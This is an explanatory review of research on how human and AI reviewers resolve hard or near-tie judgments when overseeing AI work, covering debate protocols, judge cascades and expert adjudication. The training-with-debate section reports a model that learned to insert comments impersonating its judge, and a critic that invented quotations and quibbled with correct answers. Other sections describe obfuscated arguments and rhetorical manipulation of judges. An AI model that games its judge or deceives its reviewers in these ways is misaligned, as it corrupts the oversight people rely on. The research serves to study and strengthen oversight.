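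Shi and colleagues compared the time people took with and without AI assistance. Large increases in time didn't consistently bring higher accuracy. For one pair of chatbot replies, three unassisted raters took 27 to 80 seconds each and all chose the reply the original user had preferred. Three others, who worked through smaller questions that Gemini had already answered, took 57 to 347 seconds and all chose the other reply. But the assistance gives raters more to read and can mislead them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of extra time.

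Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model. It represents a person's evidence as a running total that starts at zero and moves up or down at random, with an average drift towards one option. If someone else stops the person at time t, the chance of choosing the better option is

Φ(δ√t/α)

where δ is the drift towards the better option, α is the amount of noise, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With a drift of 0.5 and noise of 1, accuracy is 69% after one unit of time, 84% after four and 98% after sixteen. If the evidence is misleading and the drift is −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 16% and then 2%. Extra time therefore has the same limit as extra votes.

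The pattern changes when people decide for themselves when to stop. In the model, they choose an option once the running total reaches a boundary b on either side, and the odds that the choice is right are

exp(2δb/α²)

With the same drift and noise, a person who stops at a lead of 2 is right 88% of the time, and one who stops at a lead of 0.5 is right 62% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when the boundary (the lead at which a person stops) narrows over time, slower choices are less accurate, even though the person keeps gaining information. The boundary narrows in their model of someone who doesn't know how different the options are.

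Experiments often find that faster decisions are better, although the pattern can reverse when researchers reward people for speed. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that professional chess players' faster moves tended to be better, according to a computer evaluation. Strong players presumably recognise good moves quickly in some positions and have to search for them in others.

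A slow verdict can therefore signal to a developer that a case was difficult, but it doesn't show that a time limit would have improved the verdict. A quick verdict doesn't always mean that a case was easy, because a reviewer might give up immediately on a code change that looks impossible to understand. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) cautions against using response time alone to measure difficulty.

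### Time limits for close choices

Even if thinking longer improves each decision, people can spend too long on decisions that matter little. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, asked people to make 27 choices between rewards available at different times. Their model assumes that people divide their time optimally and therefore decide faster when the options differ more in value. The model explained 54% of the variance in average decision time. But people could follow this pattern and still spend too long on close choices.

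Oud et al. (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, tested this more directly. Their participants spent too much time on problems where the two rewards were similar and too little on problems where one reward was much larger. Cutting off slow decisions helped them divide their time better. The experiment supports Fredkin's paradox, at least when time spent on one choice leaves less for others.

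In another experiment, *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) varied the opportunity cost of time. They argue that it can be rational to take longer over small decisions and to make more mistakes on slow ones. A person often has to examine two options before learning that little separates them. This argument shows that slow decisions aren't proof of irrationality, but it doesn't explain the improvement from a time limit, which is the stronger evidence that people were wasting time.

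When someone reviewing an AI's work runs out of time, what they do next should depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do. They can pick either of two similar birthday poems, but they should delay a possibly sabotaged code change or pass it to someone else.

### Which disagreements discussion can resolve

Unlike a vote, which only counts what people already think, discussion can give them new evidence or point out something they missed. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues studied this with online workers who classified short texts. One task was to judge whether a text was sarcastic, which was often ambiguous. The other had objective answers: workers judged whether a text stated a particular relationship, such as one between a person and a place.

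The workers first classified each text alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Each group held two rounds of written discussion, and then each member privately gave a final answer or marked the case "irresolvable", an option that reduced the pressure to agree. Workers also chose reasons for the disagreement, including unclear definitions, missing context, contradictory evidence, overlooked details, lack of expertise and personal taste.

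Whether a group resolved its disagreement depended on the task, how much the members disagreed at first and why, and how much and how well they discussed it. Discussion could also make answers more accurate. An overlooked detail is probably the easiest problem to fix through discussion, because one person can point to it and the others can check. But two people who define sarcasm differently may understand each other perfectly after the discussion and still disagree.

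Live discussion can be particularly useful when most people start with the wrong answer. In *Cicero* (2019), online workers answered each other's specific arguments in real time. On a task about relationships stated in text, this raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in earlier systems that showed workers more general justifications. A vote would not have changed any individual worker's accuracy.

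Votes cast after a discussion are also weaker independent evidence, since three people may agree because one of them was persuasive. Developers can limit this problem by recording each person's verdict and reason before anyone talks. They could then hold discussions when someone may have missed a detail, find context when it is missing, and send disputes about definitions to the people who write the scoring guide.

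## Does debate help a judge who cannot decide?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides between them. Each debater gains by exposing mistakes in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

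After routing determines which cases people look at, debate directs their attention within a case. A reviewer who can't tell which of two long proofs is right may still be able to check the one line the debaters dispute.

### Checking one disputed step

The simplest version of debate is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a solution. The other, Bob, either accepts the result or points to one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob wins by pointing to it. He can't win this way if every step is right.

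How little the judge has to read is the subject of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They represent a task as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each turn two yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. For a circuit with s operations, they prove that

bits the judge needs to read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The first term is the length of the message Bob needs to identify one of the s operations. The other three bits are that operation's two inputs and the output Alice claims for it. With a million operations, Bob's message takes about 20 bits, so the judge reads about 23, and doubling the number of operations adds only one more. Suppose Bob points to an operation that should output 1 only if both inputs are 1, and Alice has written inputs of 1 and 0 and an output of 1. The judge can see the mistake without looking at the other 999,999 operations.

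Alice still has to write out a million values, so the method saves only the judge's time. The judge couldn't read much less than this method requires, because they need to read at least log₂(n) bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake. It also assumes everyone agrees in advance on what the steps are and the judge never misjudges one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open questions, including what happens when debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is a language model, and when a step requires a human value judgment. They also don't know whether debates between real language models would need so few checks.

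Even under these assumptions, cross-examination helps mainly when the judge sees a near tie because they lack skill. It can't settle ties between equally good answers or conflicts of preference, because neither involves a mistaken step that it could expose.

### When a conclusion depends on a narrow margin

A real opponent may be unable to find the wrong step in an argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw that the other debater can't efficiently locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol designed for this situation. The opponent only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the parts of the argument, not which part is false.

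Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly on Alice's list. The list contains two thirds of the papers, and a sixth divided by two thirds is a quarter. Bob can therefore pick one paper from the list at random and have at least a one in four chance of exposing the false claim. In general,

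chance of exposure with one check = (share said to support the claim − 1/2) / share said to support the claim

For a large body of papers, this gives:

| Share of papers said to support the claim | Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 5 |
| Two thirds | 25% | 11 |
| 60% | 17% | 17 |
| 55% | 9% | 32 |
| 51% | 2% | About 150 |

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. One false entry would reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the protocol, he can instead show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses even if the claim is true. Alice couldn't defend the opposite answer this way either, because a list with 49 papers in favour and 50 against is just as easy to reverse. An honest Alice would have to find a more robust argument, and a finely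 balanced question may not have one.

The number of papers matters much less than the margin, even when Alice has to break each supporting claim into further claims. Suppose there are three levels, each splitting a claim into 99 parts, with two thirds of the parts said to be true. The full argument then ends in 970,299 small claims. One run of the protocol follows a single path to one of these claims, which a person checks. Each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion, so about 190 runs would give a 95% chance. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only people's verdicts and no knowledge of how they reach them.

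A single error can overturn an argument even when the question isn't finely balanced. A proof with 1,000 steps fails if any step is wrong, but if there is only one mistake, checking a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Cross-examination can expose the mistake if Bob can find it. For a balanced question that rests on human judgment, even a capable opponent may not be enough, because the judge's own errors can decide the result. Suppose a judge reads all 99 papers and misclassifies 5% of them at random. If 66 papers support the claim, the judge will almost certainly find the right majority. If 50 do, the judge will find it only about 58% of the time. Debate is therefore better suited to complex questions where a few mistakes wouldn't change the answer than to questions where the considerations nearly cancel out.

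### Experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who knew little about the subject. They divided 507 participants among five procedures and covered ten topics in science and technology. Each participant first chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair of statements was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Participants in the main debate group then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

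Accuracy in this group of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, who could question a single AI advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount after debate, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had written plausible false statements and balanced the group so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The final 57.6% is still within the range that 92 people could reach by guessing. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrected mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it made people reliable judges.

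Carro and colleagues also checked whether debate helped people more when they were unsure to begin with. They split participants by initial confidence in three ways. The less confident group gained more each time, by 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a larger difference. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views to judge fact-checked claims about the disease, in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask them questions. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

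The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and judges often believed the consultant. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% still gave the right answer at the end.

The reported rates of helpful and harmful changes make it possible to work out roughly how accurate people were before the debates:

| Initial confidence | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
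|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | About 57% | 76.7% | 56.4% |
| 40% to 70% | About 56% | 66.7% | 56.3% |
| Above 70% | About 70% | 70.7% | 63.4% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 20 points among the judges who were least sure and by almost nothing among those who were most sure. The first two groups started at about the same accuracy, so the less confident group's larger gain can't be due to having more room to improve. But judging from the percentages, the low-confidence group had only about 60 debate sessions, and the same people judged several claims each, so the true difference could be much smaller.

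The sources may explain why debate worked better in this experiment. A quotation from a relevant study gives an unsure judge new evidence, whereas the debaters in the later experiment relied on what the model already knew. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, debate should do more for a judge who is unsure because of missing facts than for one who has the facts and finds them evenly balanced.

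### Confidence, votes and discussion after a debate

A judge's confidence after a debate can help a developer decide which verdicts to accept. In the 2026 experiment, 61.3% of the pooled verdicts were right. The share rose to 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75.0% among those with a confidence of at least 85. But only 27.6% of the verdicts were in the most confident group, so a developer who accepted those would still have to settle the other 72.4%, of which the human judges got about 56% right.

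Judges' confidence was a poorer guide to the outcome after consultancy than after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always giving a probability of 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

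Voting also helped, according to a reanalysis by Carro and colleagues. They formed 72 artificial groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised the final figure to 65.3%. Across the experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach the right majority about 63% of the time, which is close to the groups' results.

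Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes. Their individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Live discussion had worked much better in the *Cicero* experiment, where workers answered each other's specific arguments about a text. It may have failed to help here because participants were not experts and the AI debaters had already made the main arguments, so people had little new to tell one another.

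In a second version, each person discussed the question with two AI systems, and the rise from 54.3% to 57.1% could easily be chance. Developers who have three judges per debate therefore have more reason to collect separate votes than to organise a conversation.

### How presentation can sway a judge

Voting can't remove an error that most judges share, and a skilled debater could produce such an error on purpose. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people and 68 AI-written debates about detective puzzles. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants read only the debate, so they had to rely on the facts the two sides presented.

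In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They made the arguments longer, added technical or legal jargon, included logical fallacies, or used an early piece of information as an anchor for later ones. They did this equally often for the true and false sides. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

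This kind of influence should matter most to a judge who can't decide. In the statistical model that Liu and colleagues fitted, a manipulation adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing a side. If that amount is set to match their average effect, it would move a judge at even odds by about 9 percentage points, but a judge already 90% likely to choose one side by only about 3. A developer who used debate mainly for near ties would therefore be using it where irrelevant features of the argument can change the verdict most.

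The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and had moved none the other way. The rhetoric in ordinary debates may therefore be less effective, but an AI system trained to win could discover stronger techniques.

Speaking order had a larger apparent effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time whether that side was right or wrong. But the debates covered only four stories. The true side always spoke first for two of them and always spoke second for the other two, so the difference could partly reflect which stories were harder. Showing the same debate to different judges in both orders would separate the two explanations.

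People who recognised a manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the rest 46%. Better judges may pay more attention to physical evidence, so this doesn't show that telling judges to do so would help. It is still a reason to test a checklist on which judges note the evidence for each accusation before they choose.

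### When debate helps an AI judge

Results with AI judges have been mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to language models, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did.

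Panels of AI judges didn't reliably do better. The researchers instructed some judges to hold a true belief about the general topic and others a false one, then had them discuss the debate. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that used different models and personas. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority abandoned correct views more often than they corrected mistaken ones.

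In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when debate gives a weak judge better verdicts for training. One AI system wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the consultancy version, the first system defended its solution with no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with checkable answers.

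They measured the judge with macro-F1, a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. They also examined samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge's own checking, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% to 98% |
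| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% to 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant | 82% to 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant | 67% to 53% |

The range in the first row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written without testing it. Human review also has to meet the first condition, being more accurate than the unaided judge. With only five pairings, the researchers can't separate these two conditions from general differences in ability.

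Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, debate reduced the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed its rejection rate for correct ones. In training, accepting a wrong solution is the more serious error because it rewards the reasoning that produced the solution.

A full debate was also unnecessary. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when it saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. Elasky and colleagues suggest that, before relying on debate, developers test whether their critic is better than their judge and whether the judge checks what the critic writes.

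### Training with debate

A judge's errors become more harmful when developers use its verdicts to train another model, because that model can learn to exploit them to raise its score, a problem called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts was the reward.

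Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained them.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a reward of 1 − r when the solution received r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, a modest improvement over 72.6% without the critic. It peaked at 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. More usefully, accuracy in the debate version stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers who have no correct answers to test against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they might otherwise train for too long.

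The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote long objections and soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to restrict it to 50 to 150 words, which kept the training stable but left little room to explain a subtle error. Instructions to be honest didn't help much. Even when the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it learned to quibble with them because it was rewarded for winning.

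Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Adding a rebuttal from the model that wrote the solution made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy nearly to the stronger judge's level without a rebuttal. An extra round had not helped the stronger judge. The value of a longer debate may therefore depend on how much the judge can work out alone.

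They also tried replacing debate with pairwise comparison. Reward hacking then appeared even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the judge choose between two right or two wrong solutions may have contributed. If a model is right 70% of the time, at least 58% of random pairs of solutions to the same problem will be both right or both wrong. A judge that has to choose between them will favour something other than correctness, such as style, and training will reinforce that preference.

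## When should a hard case go to an expert?

When neither extra votes nor a debate settles a comparison, a developer can pass it to a better judge. A ladder of judges makes this routine: the cheapest judge sees every case and either decides it or passes it up, so the most expensive judge sees only the cases that all the others passed up. Passing a case up is worthwhile only if the next judge's extra accuracy on that case justifies the cost.

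### Ladders of machine judges

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use a series of language models, consulted in turn, to compare pairs of AI outputs. The system is designed to pick the output most people would prefer, and to leave a pair undecided when no model is confident enough.

The "simulated annotators" method estimates a judge's confidence. The judge receives five example comparisons with one person's choices, then gives the probability that output A is better in a new pair. The researchers repeat this with examples from four other people and average the five probabilities. If these are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the judge picks A with 62% confidence.

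On a set of chatbot answers, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72, compared with taking a single probability from the model. Much of the improvement didn't depend on imitating real people, since the calibration error was still only 0.113 when the researchers replaced the choices in the examples with random ones. Real choices mattered more on summaries, where they reduced the error from 0.079 to 0.039.

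The developer then chooses a target rate of agreement with people, such as 80%, and collects about 500 comparisons with human labels. The developer starts with a very strict confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. They use that count to calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing for luck in the sample. They then lower the threshold step by step, stopping just before the limit passes 20%.

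The allowance for luck shrinks as the sample grows. With the settings that Jung and colleagues used, a threshold with 100 labelled cases above it passes if the judge disagrees with people on at most 14. With 400 cases, the limit is 69, or 17%. The method guarantees, with 90% probability, that the judge will agree with people on at least 80% of the new cases it accepts, if those cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

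Each model on the ladder has its own threshold. Jung and colleagues started with the small Mistral 7B, moved up to GPT-3.5 and finished with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Material | Required agreement with people | Pairs judged | Pairs left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 79% | 21% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63% | 37% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 56% | 44% |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. The ladder agreed with people on more than 80% of the pairs it judged, and the two cheaper models made 88% of those judgments.

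A judge can agree with people and still be wrong. If the people who supplied the labels preferred longer answers, a judge with the same bias would easily pass the test. The guarantee also covers only average agreement, so a judge could meet it while agreeing with people 95% of the time on everyday questions and 50% on medical ones.

The undecided pairs were harder for people too. Jung and colleagues set the required agreement at 90%, had three to five people compare each pair, and measured the share who picked the more popular output. That share averaged 82% on the undecided pairs and 90% on the others. Random choices would give between 69% and 75%, because even guesses produce a majority. So a developer who added a person to the top of this ladder would give that person many pairs on which people disagree.

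### What later ladders add

The original guarantee does not hold when a judge has to choose among more than two options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) restores it by splitting each judge's work into two stages. With ten options and a target of 81% agreement, this method met the target in 91% to 95% of tests, and the strongest of the three models handled fewer than 30% of the cases.

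*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) gives each judge a second, lower confidence threshold. A judge might accept a case at 90% confidence, pass it to a larger model between 60% and 90%, and drop it below 60%. This saves money because small and large models often have low confidence on the same cases. A developer could send the dropped cases straight to a person instead of paying to run them through each larger model first.

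A ladder gains little accuracy when its judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested ladders that started with the cheap judge JEV on nine sets of human-rated material. On seven of them, a ladder matched the best language-model judge for less than half the cost. But accuracy barely improved, because the second judge tended to be wrong where JEV was. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast judging models, concludes that a ladder needs judges that are wrong on different cases, not just a stronger judge at the top.

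Bringing in a human expert is one way to add a judge whose errors differ from the models'. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that can pass a question from a small model to a large one and then to human experts, and that adjusts as feedback arrives. The system beat single models on two sets of science questions and one set of medical questions, but not on a second medical set. These are exam questions with an answer key, so the experiment can't show whether experts would settle cases that have no agreed answer.

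### What happens when specialists discuss a case

Diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the triage experiment, offers a better test. Doctors grade retinal photographs for it on a five-point scale and often disagree. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately, then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

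Individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases which that consensus rated moderate or worse. A majority vote caught 88%, and the remaining 12% emerged only in discussion. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the same specialists produced the consensus, but the reasons for the changes suggest that many were real corrections.

Three ophthalmologists, eye doctors with less training in the retina than the specialists, also graded the photographs. Where their majority differed from the specialists' consensus, the most common causes were tiny bulges in blood vessels that the ophthalmologists had missed (36%), marks on the image that weren't part of the eye (20%), and uncertainty about whether a spot was a bulge or a bleed (16%). Other disagreements among the specialists came from ambiguities in the grading scale, and many of these disappeared once the specialists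 agreed on sharper definitions.

A consensus is more convincing if another panel would reach it too. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 photographs, four remotely and one in person. The remote panels' final grades closely matched those of the in-person panel, with scores of 0.92 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Panels that assessed specific features of the eye reached consensus in fewer rounds.

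Chest X-rays gave less encouraging results. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists examine 1,100 images for six kinds of abnormality. Members of each panel discussed their disagreements online without knowing who the others were. They resolved 88% of the disagreements within two rounds, but the two panels often resolved them differently. The table shows agreement between the panels, where 1 is again perfect and 0 is chance:

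| Abnormality | One radiologist from each panel | Majority votes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion helped most with fractures and fluid. A fracture is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so the main problem is detecting it. Counting a fracture as present if any of the three radiologists reported it gave agreement of 0.75 without discussion. Fluid and heart size depend more on the threshold each radiologist uses. Agreement on nodules fell because one panel tended to record "possible" where the other recorded "absent".

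### Predicting which cases need a second opinion

A hospital can't give every retinal photograph to a panel, so it needs to predict which ones doctors would disagree about. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of doing this. One trains a model to predict the grade and uses the model's uncertainty to predict disagreement. The other trains a model to predict disagreement directly.

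A model's uncertainty can differ from doctors' disagreement because doctors know things that the model doesn't. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their medical histories lead every doctor to choose grade 1 for one patient and grade 3 for the other. A model that sees only the photographs can do no better than give each grade a 50% chance. That looks like a near tie, although the doctors agree about both patients. A model trained to predict disagreement among doctors would learn that there is none in these cases.

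In the experiment, direct prediction identified disputed cases with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the best version of the usual method. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.81 to 0.79, when the models predicted where doctors' individual grades would differ from a specialist panel's final grade. The direct method ranked photographs for review about as accurately as collecting grades from five doctors and ranking by how far those grades differed from the final grade. The usual method was about as accurate as using grades from four doctors. For AI oversight, this is a reason to record where human reviewers disagree, because a developer can train a model on those records.

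Researchers can check some expert decisions in breast screening against later events. European guidelines suggest that two people read each mammogram and that a meeting or a further reader settles disagreements. Robinson and Johnston's *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (2024) reviewed the cases of 815 women whose readings had conflicted at one screening unit. The consensus meetings recalled 312 of them for further tests, which found 40 cancers. Recalling only women whom both readers had flagged would have missed all 40 at that stage, while recalling all 815 would have meant testing another 503 women.

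A disagreement between evaluators can remain informative after experts have settled it. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which a higher share of women cleared by a consensus meeting developed cancer between screening rounds than of women cleared by both readers from the start. A developer should therefore keep a record that a case was disputed, even when an expert has approved it.

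### When committees of experts disagree

Research review is a harder test, because committees have to judge importance and originality as well as facts. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed the 2014 experiment, which they had run themselves. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported the 2021 one:

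| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached opposite decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In 2021, the two committees had 99 accepted papers in common, compared with about 45 if each had chosen at random. They agreed much less about the very best papers. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

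After the 2021 decisions, the organisers asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of responses, they said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they thought their own committee had been right, and in 7% the other committee. Some disputes were about the value of the work. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed. Another round of expert review could settle disputes where one committee had missed something, but for borderline papers it would mostly produce another arbitrary decision.

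Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores reflected a common view of the paper and half was the individual reviewer's opinion. In their simulation, adding reviewers made decisions more consistent, but with diminishing returns. Seven years later, rejected papers with higher scores had slightly more citations, but scores and citations were not significantly related among accepted papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

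Evidence from grant panels is similar. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues, which found that panel discussion didn't make reviews of medical research proposals more reliable. They also cite a 2017 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, in which four panels of experienced reviewers scored the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Discussion made scores more similar within each panel but less similar between panels. Agreement within a single panel can therefore be weak evidence that its answer is right.

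### Drawing lots near the funding line

Some funders respond to this by drawing lots. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013, drawing from the proposals that meet its basic criteria. The Swiss National Science Foundation lets panels draw lots when they can't separate proposals near the funding line on merit. The panels still fund the strongest proposals and reject the weakest.

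The main argument for a lottery is that further discussion takes experts' time without reliably finding the better proposal. A lottery can also be fairer than a tie-break that always favours the same kind of applicant. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue that if conference reviewers can't avoid some errors, it may be better for those errors to vary than for reviewers to always reject the same type of paper. A committee that judged papers by counting their references, for example, would be perfectly consistent but make bad decisions.

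A lottery discards whatever the experts know about the proposals in it. About half of the variation in NeurIPS scores reflected opinions that reviewers shared, so drawing lots among all but the best and worst papers would waste a lot of information. The lottery should include only proposals that another panel could easily have ranked differently.

### Work that no single expert can judge

For some questions, each expert knows only part of what is needed. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from judgments like this.

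Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in their field is correct. Among the questions where the specialist says it is not, let q be the share on which the AI also avoided that answer.

This share overstates accuracy, because a wrong AI answer is often different from the one the specialist rejected. With four options, a wrong answer avoids the rejected one two times out of three. If A is the AI's accuracy, then

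q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If the AI avoids the rejected answer 90% of the time on four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

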